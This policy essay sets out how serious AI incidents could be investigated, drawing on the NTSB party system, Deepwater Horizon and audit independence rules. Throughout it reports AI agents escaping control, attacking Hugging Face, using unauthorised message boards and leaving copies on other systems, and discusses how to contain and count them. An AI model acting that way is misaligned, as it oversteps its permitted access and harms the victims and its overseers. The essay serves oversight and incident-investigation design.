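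Suppose five developers are equally likely to have the next serious incident. Under a strict access clause, the responsible developer loses $50 million because investigators find things it would rather have hidden. Each of the other four gains $20 million by learning how to avoid the fault. Before the incident, each company expects to lose $10 million from the clause (a fifth of $50 million) and to gain $16 million (four-fifths of $20 million), so all five should sign. After the incident, only the responsible developer's consent matters, and it would lose $50 million by agreeing.

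The argument is weaker for a developer that expects an incident. With these figures, a company would refuse to sign if it thought its chance of having the next incident was above about 29%, and such a company may be the one that officials most need to bind. Developers would also bargain in their own interest before an incident, as they would during one. The only difference is that they would be less able to shape the terms around a particular embarrassment.

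Early terms would also help Ana, who would know what she could tell officials before anyone called her.

### How air accident investigators use the manufacturer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It has about 400 employees and handles roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to its document *The Party System*. That is about six per employee, counting staff who aren't investigators, so the board relies on the companies involved for much of its expertise.

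The US National Transportation Safety Board makes outside organisations "parties" to its investigations. After an airliner crashes, the parties might include the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a legal right to take part. The investigator in charge chooses the other parties from organisations whose staff, activities or products played a part in the accident and that can supply people with useful technical skills.

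Those people join groups that each study one subject, such as the engines or the maintenance records. An NTSB investigator chairs each group. Members sign the group's notes before they leave the scene, and anyone who disagrees can add a written objection to the notes.

The board bars lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming compensation. It also generally keeps out company executives, unless the group needs their expertise. Under the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, a company should also avoid, where practicable, sending anyone directly involved in the accident. Investigators can still interview those people as witnesses. By that standard, a colleague of Ana's would represent A on the team, and Ana, who helped train the failed model, would answer questions. Boeing can easily find an engineer who had nothing to do with a particular aircraft, but an AI developer might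 have only a few people who understand the model, all of whom worked on it.

Each representative signs NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, and the main conditions are simple:

- The party may not withhold any relevant information from the board.
- Representatives are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit.
- They may not pass information to colleagues outside the investigation without the permission of the investigator in charge.
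- The company leaves public statements about the investigation to the board.

As an exception to the third condition, if a manufacturer needs to warn airlines about a dangerous part, the investigator can let it send them the facts. The company must also tell the board about any review of its own procedures prompted by the accident, and hand over the findings.

Companies can sign the form quickly because it already exists. Boeing signed it two days after a panel blew out of one of its aircraft in January 2024. OpenAI and METR reached their agreement eight days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

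### Why parties do not write the analysis

Parties help collect facts and check the draft factual reports. They may also submit their own conclusions, which the NTSB puts on the public record. But NTSB staff write the analysis, and board members decide the probable cause at a public meeting where the parties cannot speak to them.

The split uses a company's knowledge where others can most easily check it. A Boeing engineer can explain how many bolts should hold a panel in place, and the airline's engineer can check the answer against the drawings. But if the Boeing engineer had to say whether the bolts were missing because Boeing trained its workers badly, they would be judging their own employer. In an AI investigation, A's engineers could likewise explain what a log entry means, while officials decide whether A's training caused the failure.

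The boundary is less clear for AI, because the choice of which training runs to compare may largely determine the answer, and officials might need A's help to choose. In aviation, the board partly addresses this problem by having its own staff decide what tests to run, who runs them and who watches.

The board also has legal powers to inspect wreckage and factories, copy records, and subpoena documents and testimony. A company that refuses to be a party therefore loses its seat on the team but is still subject to the investigation.

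### How the board has punished breaches

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9. On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, a senior Boeing executive, discussed the accident at a media briefing without the consent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was investigating it. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) complained in a letter to Boeing's chief executive that she had released confidential information and speculated about the cause. Some of what she told reporters was inaccurate or new to the investigators. The NTSB had already warned Boeing once that year.

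The board considered removing Boeing from the investigation but kept it as a party, which kept it bound by the agreement. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were producing, barred it from questioning other participants at a hearing in August, and told the Justice Department about the breach. In NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the board objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a hunt for the individual who had worked on the plug. In its final finding, in June 2025, the board blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing.

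The board has removed other parties from investigations altogether. It removed American Airlines from an investigation of a 2010 runway overrun after the airline's technicians downloaded data from a flight recorder before handing the recorder over. In 2014 it removed the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from a crash investigation for commenting in public. It revoked Tesla's party status in 2018 after the company published its own account of a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system, though Tesla maintained that it had withdrawn.

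In each case the company lost something it wanted, such as early news of the findings or a chance to influence how investigators saw the evidence, while the board kept its power to demand records. An AI agency without subpoena power would lose access to A's logs if it expelled A.

Public comments are also much easier to detect than missing documents. After a TWA Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, investigators asked Boeing, a party to the investigation, for anything it knew about heat building up in the central fuel tank. Boeing replied that it had no test data on this, but in 1980 its military division had studied overheating in the same tank on a version of the 747.

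GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999) reports that a Boeing librarian found the study during a clear-out in December 1997, and that Boeing passed it to the Air Force, which had paid for it. NTSB and Boeing's commercial division told GAO that they first heard of it at a meeting in March 1999. NTSB received the full text that June, after a Senate subcommittee intervened. Boeing blamed human error for an incomplete search and argued that the two aircraft differed too much for the study to be very useful. NTSB's chairman and its head of aviation safety thought that having the study in 1996 would have saved valuable time.

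GAO's account gives no evidence that anyone at Boeing deliberately hid the study. But even a company that promises to withhold nothing can fail to disclose what its search misses. Anthropic also found this in August 2026, when it learned that its first search of its transcripts had missed an incident. Investigators should ask to see how a company searched, and repeat part of the search themselves.

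### RAND's criticism

In the late 1990s, the board's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned the research organisation RAND to study the party system. According to Salon (1999), defenders of the system argued that everyone on the team had a conflict of interest and that the conflicts balanced one another. Critics replied that the board relied on likely defendants for information and did too little to make them disclose what might incriminate them.

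RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party process worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could compromise the integrity of an investigation or appear to. It also criticised the board's own training, equipment and control of information. According to a Congressional Research Service review (2006), RAND thought the problem was growing because a major crash could cost a company more than before and the board's findings carried more weight in the resulting lawsuits. RAND recommended bringing academics and private consultants fully into the party process, and agreeing terms with government laboratories and universities before they were needed. In 2006, such experts still had mostly supporting roles.

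The same review describes an investigation in which the parties put pressure on the board. In November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus crashed in New York after its pilot's rudder movements tore off the tail fin. The airline had an interest in blaming the rudder controls, and Airbus in blaming the airline's training. Both companies were kept out of the board's analysis, but according to the board's former chair, they intensely lobbied the members who would vote on it. She maintained that such lobbying had delayed investigations without changing their outcome. However, the board split over the order of the causes, and the majority put more emphasis on the rudder design and less on the training than the board's staff had proposed. The majority could defend this because the new safety recommendations dealt mainly with the design.

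Conflicts of interest can balance one another only if the opposing parties know enough to challenge each other. Airbus and American Airlines both understood the aircraft. In an AI incident, the victim of a break-in could challenge A's account of what the agents did, but perhaps nobody outside A could challenge its account of the training. RAND's advice to bring in independent experts therefore matters more for AI than for aviation.

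### What exists for AI in December 2026

No AI agency has the NTSB's combination of a standard agreement and legal powers. These are the nearest equivalents:

| Terms | Do they cover incidents? | Can anyone enforce them? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Partly, through assessments after release | No |
| Anthropic's June 2026 commitments | Jailbreaks and misuse, but not escapes | Only through official pressure |
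| UK AISI's agreements | They mainly concern testing and research | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly for models already on the market | Yes, with large fines |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, as a duty to report | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, as a duty to report, from January 2027 | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million |

CAISI's first agreements date from August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Elon Musk's xAI signed a similar agreement under President Biden, but nobody announced it, so it could not reassure the public that its terms were fair. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* reported that the agreement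 became public in early 2025, when Ben Buchanan mentioned it in a podcast interview. By then Musk was leading a cost-cutting drive that threatened the institute's staff.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the parties had renegotiated their earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. The agreements allow tests before release, assessments after it and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Assessments after release could include diagnosing a public model that had failed. The agreements less clearly cover an escape during a company's own tests, like the one that reached Hugging Face.

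CAISI cannot compel a developer to cooperate under these agreements, though a company that values the government's goodwill may find them hard to ignore. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) traces OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June to voluntary agreements of this kind and notes that OpenAI complied under protest. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting of the most powerful models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Axios reported that month that both Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed the administration to codify the review process.

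Anthropic made its own commitments on 30 June, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5. There were four:

- to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the government;
- to supply staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

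The second commitment is the closest to an incident duty, but it covers people misusing a model, not a model acting on its own. Anthropic also promised to place its technical staff alongside government testers. That would help a small agency learn quickly, but the testers would come to depend on the company for explanations and computing power. None of the four commitments restricts what those staff may report back to Anthropic.

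The commerce secretary's power to reimpose the export controls is a much stronger sanction than a contract normally provides, but he would decide both whether a breach had occurred and how to punish it. Anthropic also made these commitments while trying to get its product back on the market, so they are a poor example of terms agreed before anyone knew who would need them. The company wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

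UK AISI works under voluntary agreements too. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that set out broad aims for cooperation, including on security research. The memoranda do not require either company to hand over its logs after an incident.

### Compulsory powers in Europe and the American states

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through a technical connection or by examining its source code. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, provided they are independent of AI providers, which would exclude Ana and Chloe. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces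 a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. But the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might struggle to use these powers on an unreleased model that escaped. A voluntary code of practice fills some of this gap and asks signatories to keep incident records for at least five years.

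The Commission may also find it hard to use its powers quickly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act splits enforcement between the EU's AI Office and national authorities in ways that could delay action, and that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise it requires.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives officials a special power to run the failed model or question its engineers, though prosecutors can use their general powers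 to demand evidence. Perez points out that state AI laws also do not give officials the power to stop a running system.

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified what evidence a company must preserve or when it may restart the system. A company might follow every reporting rule and still delete the logs before an investigator arrives three days after a failure.

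### Six clauses

A standard agreement could fill many of these gaps. It would bind each developer before an incident, in terms like these:

1. When an incident or near-miss begins, the developer stops deleting relevant logs, transcripts, model versions and internal messages.
2. Within 24 hours, it gives officials complete logs and a secure way to run the models involved. It also hands over the results of its own investigation as they emerge.
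3. It keeps a current list of staff who can explain its models, and releases them in writing from confidentiality and non-disparagement duties when they speak to officials.
4. It may correct facts and request redactions in categories fixed in advance, but it may not edit or block the findings.
5. Staff who join the investigation do not discuss its findings with the company's lawyers.
6. The developer does not punish anyone for giving officials accurate information, and someone outside the company settles disputes about this.

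The first clause will work only if companies store records routinely, because they may notice an incident late. Boeing told the NTSB in 2024 that it could find no record of the work on the door plug, and that it had recorded over the factory's security camera footage. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards by May, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so a developer should probably keep all agent logs for at least 90 days. This need not be expensive, since storing 200 terabytes at $20 a terabyte per month costs $4,000 a month. The developer could also send officials a daily hash of the logs, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Officials could then detect tampering without holding the developer's secrets.

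Running the failed model is riskier than reading its logs, which is why OpenAI had locked its main model away. The agreement could require that the model be run on an isolated computer, with two people present and a limit on what it could do. If the company thought even this was too dangerous, it would have to explain its reasons to the officials instead of deciding alone.

The experts listed in the third clause need the authority to answer requests as well as permission to do so. The NTSB expects each party's coordinator to be able to respond with little need for approval from superiors. An AI developer should also name deputies, since people change jobs often, and for each model it should list at least one engineer who did not work on it. The release from confidentiality would cover only conversations with officials, who would still have to protect the developer's trade secrets.

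Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement with METR's embedded team comes closest to the fourth clause. An agreement with a government could go further by requiring an independent person to rule on disputed redactions within a day.

Companies would resist the fifth clause most, and they would have a point. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI faced demands from 15 state attorneys general, and its lawyers could hardly defend it without knowing the facts. The clause should therefore let the lawyers interview other staff and read the company's own records, but it would stop them from learning through Ana which explanation officials doubted. Any employee officials interviewed could still bring her own lawyer. The restriction could end when the fact-finding ended, as the NTSB's limits on sharing facts within a company normally do.

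Protection from retaliation would have to cover pay, promotion and the vesting of shares as well as dismissal. If A refused Ana a promotion within two years of the investigation, the terms could require A to show that it had a reason other than retaliation. An agreement between A and the government might not let Ana sue if A broke it, so A should put the same protection in her employment contract.

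Until Congress makes such terms compulsory, the government could write them into its contracts to buy AI models. A developer that broke them would risk losing that business. These contracts wouldn't bind companies that sold nothing to the government, and officials might be reluctant to cancel a contract for a model their agencies relied on.

### Whether binding terms discourage candour

Developers could object that engineers will be less honest if everything they record has to go to the government. An engineer might tell a colleague over lunch that "the agent tried to escape again" instead of writing it in a shared channel. Her manager might avoid calling an event a near-miss because the word would trigger the first clause. Officials would then learn less from the documents, even if they received every one they had asked for.

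The door plug investigation suggests that the worry is reasonable. Boeing took two months to give the NTSB the names of the 25 members of its factory's door team, and handed them over after the board's chair complained to the Senate. A week later she told senators that the attention to names was becoming a problem, because it might discourage front-line workers from talking to investigators. The board still insisted on having the information, but kept it from the public and promised to protect the workers' identities.

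Denmark tried a similar combination on a larger scale in 2001, when it required pilots and air traffic controllers to report certain safety problems and promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to those who did. Reports to the Danish air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of the increase came from minor events that nobody had previously thought worth reporting, and the figures don't show how much was due to the duty and how much to the promise. But they suggest that a legal duty doesn't always make people say less.

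American aviation law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can generally use the underlying facts. An AI law could copy this, so that an engineer's frank opinion about the cause did not become the main evidence in a lawsuit against her employer. It should not protect companies that destroy logs or lie to investigators, and a federal agreement could not stop Alabama from pursuing its own case.

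Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee candour either, as the cautious drafting of the METR team's report on OpenAI shows. Ana would have little to gain by leaving out the awkward parts if she knew that she could not lose her job for what she said, that officials would not publish her name, and that A had to hand over the logs anyway.

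## Where independent expertise can come from, and which tasks need it

Terms agreed in advance could give officials A's logs on the first day, but someone would still have to read them. Officials will want that person to be independent, which can mean several things. Dev owns no part of A, but his nonprofit needs A's permission to do its work. Chloe has no obligations to A, but her employer gains if A fails.

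### Five kinds of independence

An investigator can be independent of a developer in at least five ways:

- **Money:** she owns no shares in the company, and her organisation does not rely on its fees.
- **Employment:** she does not work there and has no job there to return to or hope for.
- **Access:** she can read the records and run the model without the company's permission.
- **Politics:** no official can punish her for an unwelcome finding.
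- **Habits of thought:** she did not learn the subject from the company's staff or build her reputation on its methods.

Few people have all five. A government tester who has sold her shares can still lose her post for embarrassing a minister, and a professor with a permanent job may be unable to see the logs.

Disclosure forms usually don't cover dependence on access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over an evaluation's design from control over the computers, models and money it needs. In the 12 African projects it covers, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Kenya's AI safety institute, for example, wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for an international test of AI agents in 2025, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. The sample is small and none of the projects investigated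 an accident, but the METR team had a similar problem at OpenAI, where it decided how to analyse the transcripts but could see only those OpenAI allowed.

### Seven sources of experts

Governments could look for experts in at least seven places. This table compares how useful each would be in the first days after A's model failed:

| Source | Skill with the failed model | Speed | Access to A's records |
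|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent government staff | Medium: they test many models but do not train frontier ones | Hours | Voluntary in the US and UK, compulsory in the EU |
| Nonprofit evaluators | High on behaviour, lower on training | Days | A can refuse |
| Audit firms | High on security and record-keeping, low on training | Weeks, unless already under contract | Whatever A's contract allows |
| Universities and public laboratories | High on methods, but few have worked with models this large | Days to weeks | None of their own |
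| The EU's scientific panel | Varies by member | Probably weeks, since members have other jobs | Through the European Commission |
| Former developer staff | High, but it dates quickly | Days | None of their own |
| A federal investigative body (proposed) | Depends on whom it could hire | Hours, once it existed | Compulsory |

The same sources look quite different when compared on independence:

| Source | Money | Employment | Politics | Habits of thought |
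|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent government staff | Strong: ethics law limits their shares | Fairly strong, though some may want a job at a developer | Weak: their superiors can overrule or remove them | Mixed: some came from developers |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Fairly strong if donors pay | Fairly strong | Fairly strong, though donors may have views | Weak: they mix socially with developers' staff |
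| Audit firms | Weak if developers pay them | Fairly strong | Fairly strong, unless they also want government contracts | Fairly strong: they come from another profession |
| Universities and public laboratories | Mixed: some take developers' grants or free computing | Strong for permanent staff | Mixed: governments fund many of them | Fairly strong: academics often disagree |
| The EU's scientific panel | Strong: the rules require it | Strong | Fairly strong: members may not take instructions | Mixed |
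| Former developer staff | Strong once they have sold their shares | Medium: they may want to go back | Fairly strong | Weak |
| A federal investigative body (proposed) | Strong | Fairly strong | Depends on how easily a president could dismiss its leaders | Depends on whom it could hire |

These ratings are judgements, and individuals will differ from their group, but no source rates well on everything. The most skilled people tend to think least independently, because they learned their skills at a developer or among its staff. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Hiring from several sources therefore helps only if the people have different backgrounds. A team with one member each from government, a nonprofit and a university could be made up of three former employees of the same developer.

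Audit firms are used to demanding documents from uncooperative clients, and most of their staff have never worked at an AI developer. But they also sell other services, which can create conflicts of interest. Anthropic has chosen Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation, and Accenture also earns money by installing Anthropic's models for other companies.

A cooling-off period makes former staff more independent but less skilled. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker showing that leading developers release a model about every two months. At that rate, A would have released about seven models in the 14 months since Ben left.

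### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act creates a panel of independent experts to advise the European Commission on general-purpose models. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members need current expertise in AI and must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence requirement is much broader than a ban on ties to the company under investigation. It would exclude Chloe as well as Ana, and probably a professor on the payroll of a firm that sells medical AI. Members must also publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

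Ben could probably qualify if he has no new job in the industry. Dev's case is less clear, because his nonprofit's work depends on free access to developers' models.

The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It cannot demand records itself, but the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate a model and obtain access for them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning nonprofit, draft rules would extend that access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can see. Panel members would then depend much less on A's goodwill than METR's team did on OpenAI's. They would still be part-time advisers, so they seem better suited to checking a diagnosis than to producing one overnight.

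### What the audit standards require

Three sets of rules for AI evaluators deal with conflicts of interest in detail. The first is an auditing proposal that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. The second, AEF-1, is a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent tests, and it comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The third is from Kalkar and colleagues, who wrote in November about "independent verification organisations", which a government would license to check AI systems.

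| | Brundage and colleagues | AEF-1 | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one company's fees | No "material" dependence | Disclose it | Companies pay into a common fund and do not choose their evaluator |
| Shares in the company | None for the lead auditor; others disclose theirs | Recusal if the evaluator or close family own shares directly | Same as AEF-1 |
| Payment that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Banned, including extra pay for finding more faults |

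Brundage and colleagues note that other professions usually treat a client as material if it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that AI auditors could stay below either limit because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose a firm audits five of them for $2 million each per year. It would need more than $10 million a year from other clients to keep each developer below 10% of its income, or more than about $3.3 million to keep each below 15%.

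A limit of this kind can also miss cases where part of a large firm depends heavily on one client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. This was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide income, but it mattered far more to the partners who handled the account. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also forbid evaluators to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate.

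Their common fund would help more in an emergency than a revenue limit would. Part of it would be a protected reserve for responding to incidents and repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* similarly argues for setting up trusted testing bodies before a disaster, modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection organisations.

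Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. If that would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor. This role would suit Ben, who could explain how A's training records fit together without deciding what they prove.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, shows how an evaluator can apply AEF-1. Companies pay for some of its tests, and it discloses this in its public reports. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions affect its conclusions. In an emergency, AEF-1's requirement for enough time would be the hardest to meet, because a thorough test may take weeks, whereas a disclosure form takes an hour.

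The people writing the standards have interests too. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute that promotes independent auditing. Two of the organisations behind the November paper work in AI evaluation. Both groups of authors might benefit from a larger market for their skills, but this does not weaken the case for banning payment by result.

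### Political pressure on government staff

None of these rules would protect an official from pressure by her own government, which is why critics worry about CAISSI's closeness to the White House. Congress started asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on certain AI systems, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Political pressure can also work against a developer. During the Fable 5 dispute, an official who concluded that Anthropic's safeguards were adequate would have contradicted an administration already fighting the company.

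Recusal does little about this, because every official in the agency has the same superiors. Fixed terms, a duty to publish findings and a right to record dissent would help more, though these also have limits. National Transportation Safety Board members serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure political or ideological conflicts well. A government could still avoid relying only on its own staff. If Dev's nonprofit and a government tester examined the same logs separately, A could pressure one and ministers could pressure the other, but neither A nor the ministers could easily control both.

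### Proposals for a federal investigative body

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They argued that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could open an investigation only after a defined trigger and would have to limit it to that incident.

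Congress has so far used weaker tools. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that month, complaining that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and a deadline, but The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that the letter was not a subpoena.

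Several bills would create parts of such a system. The FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessments twice a year. It would also require GAO, Congress's audit office, to report annually on whether auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

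Illinois has gone further than Congress on routine audits. From 2028, it will require large frontier developers to hire competent and financially independent auditors every year. These auditors would gain training and inside knowledge of a developer before an emergency, although an annual audit would not diagnose the emergency itself.

Subpoenas can also be slow to enforce. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, sent subpoenas to the drilling company Transocean after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Transocean argued that the board had no authority over the accident, and an appeals court did not reject this argument until 2014. A presidential commission on the disaster had no subpoena power, because the Senate did not pass a bill that the House had approved by 420 votes to 1, but it still published its report within nine months. A new AI body would therefore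 need clear jurisdiction and the right to secure logs from the first day, as well as the power to summon witnesses later.

It would also have to recruit from the same small pool as everyone else. The law could give it access and some political independence, but many of its first investigators would probably be people like Ben.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Oil flowed from the well beneath it into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP ran the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

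BP and the rest of the oil industry had the underwater robots, the ships and the engineers who knew how to use them. Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral in charge of the response, asked what he was supposed to replace BP with. So BP's engineers designed and carried out most of the attempts to stop the leak, but they needed officials' approval.

BP also helped shape the public's idea of how much oil was escaping, where its interests differed sharply from the public's. The civil penalty under the Clean Water Act depended on the number of barrels spilled, up to $1,100 each, or $4,300 if the company had been grossly negligent. These were the official estimates:

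| Date in 2010 | Source | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | 1,000 |
| 28 April | NOAA, the government's ocean agency | 5,000 |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–19,000 |
| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000–40,000 |
| 15 June | Government scientists, including the group | 35,000–60,000 |
| 2 August | Government scientists, including the group | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

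In May, the government created the Flow Rate Technical Group, which included government scientists and academics and was led by Marcia McNutt, the head of the US Geological Survey. One of its teams estimated the plume's speed by tracking swirls of oil from frame to frame in BP's underwater video. The team multiplied that speed by the area of the plume's cross-section to get the total flow, then estimated how much of it was oil rather than gas. Pressure readings taken when BP closed the well in July made the final estimate more reliable.

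The final total was 4.9 million barrels. At trial, BP argued for about 3.3 million. In 2015 a judge settled on 4 million, of which BP had captured 810,000 before they reached the sea. The maximum penalty on the remaining 3.19 million barrels, at the higher rate, was $13.7 billion. If the well had leaked 5,000 barrels a day throughout, the total would have been 435,000 barrels and the maximum penalty about $1.9 billion. (BP eventually agreed to pay $5.5 billion.)

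BP kept using the figure of 5,000 barrels a day in public although it had much higher estimates. According to the SEC, BP's internal data suggested that the flow could be as high as 146,000. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over the flow rate and paid $525 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors. A jury later acquitted the BP executive whom prosecutors had accused of lying to investigators about the estimates.

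Some of the error was the government's, since the figure of 5,000 barrels a day came from NOAA. Politics may also have played a part. Staff of the presidential commission reported that the White House budget office had stopped NOAA from publishing its worst-case models early in the spill, though the administration disputed this. But the main obstacle to an accurate estimate was a lack of data. When BP released a short video in May, Steven Wereley, an engineer at Purdue University, estimated the flow within a day or so at about 70,000 barrels a day, which was too high but much closer than the official figure.

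The low estimate also made it harder to stop the leak. In late May BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping heavy mud into the well. Its own engineers had calculated that this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day, and the attempt failed. Officials might have backed a different method sooner if they had known the true flow, although the judge did not find BP grossly negligent in its efforts to stop the leak. An expert with a conflict of interest can therefore cause harm even in a task where she wants the same result as everyone else, if she also controls a measurement the task depends on.

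BP was also right to want the well kept shut after it closed a new cap on 15 July. The pressure was lower than expected, and some government scientists wanted to reopen the well because they feared that oil was leaking underground. Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey worked through the night on a computer model and showed that the reading could be normal for a reservoir that had already lost so much oil. Officials could accept BP's view because someone outside the company had tested it, and the well stayed shut.

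BP also published its own investigation that September, in which it blamed a series of failures by several companies. The presidential commission's chief lawyer said he agreed with about 90% of it. But BP had paid less attention to its own management's decisions. In 2014 the judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. A company's account may be accurate about the machinery and still omit what matters most for assigning blame.

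### Which tasks a conflicted expert can do

The same division of work could apply to an AI incident. An expert with a conflict can reasonably do a task if she wants it to succeed, other people can quickly see whether it has, and they can undo a mistake. By this test, the five main tasks differ a good deal:

| Task | How others can check the work | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment: stopping the agents | Victims and cloud providers can see whether the activity stops | Ana and her colleagues, with an official approving each step |
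| Repair: changing the model so that it does not happen again | Outsiders can test the new version | Ana's team builds it; Dev tests it |
| Measurement: finding out how far the agents got | A second team can repeat the count | Dev and government staff |
| Finding the cause | Only by making another diagnosis | Government staff and Dev, with help from Ben |
| Deciding the consequences | Appeal or later review | Officials only |

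**Containment** is the task where A's staff are most useful and their interests are closest to the public's, because A wants its agents to stop attacking other companies. Ana could do this work as A's employee, without joining the government. But she should not declare the danger over, because that is a measurement task. Someone also has to copy the logs before she starts, because wiping an infected machine destroys evidence.

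A's engineers are also the natural choice to repair the model, but they have an obvious reason to call an inadequate repair good enough. Dev should therefore choose the tests and keep some of them secret. SecureBio keeps some of its own tests secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

The equivalent of measuring the oil flow is counting how many systems the agents entered and checking whether any copies remain. A low count would reduce A's liability, just as a low flow rate would have reduced BP's. Ana could explain what a log entry meant, but Dev's team should do the counting. They can get some evidence without A. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers how outsiders could look for unexpected connections between computers and for traffic to the cloud services that run large models. It also concedes that many of the most telling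 records belong to companies, so this would be more a check on A's logs than a replacement for them.

Chloe could also contribute measurements, if someone else repeated them. The Deepwater Horizon commission used a rival in this way when it asked Chevron, another oil company, to test cement made to Halliburton's recipe. None of Chevron's nine tests produced a stable mixture. Halliburton objected that the ingredients were not the ones used on the rig, which was at least a specific complaint that another laboratory could investigate.

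Finding the cause needs independence most, because nobody can directly check whether the answer is right. Ben could suggest where to look and explain A's methods, under the limits already described. Ana would be a witness. Someone with no tie to A should choose which explanations to test and should write the conclusion, much as National Transportation Safety Board staff do after an air crash.

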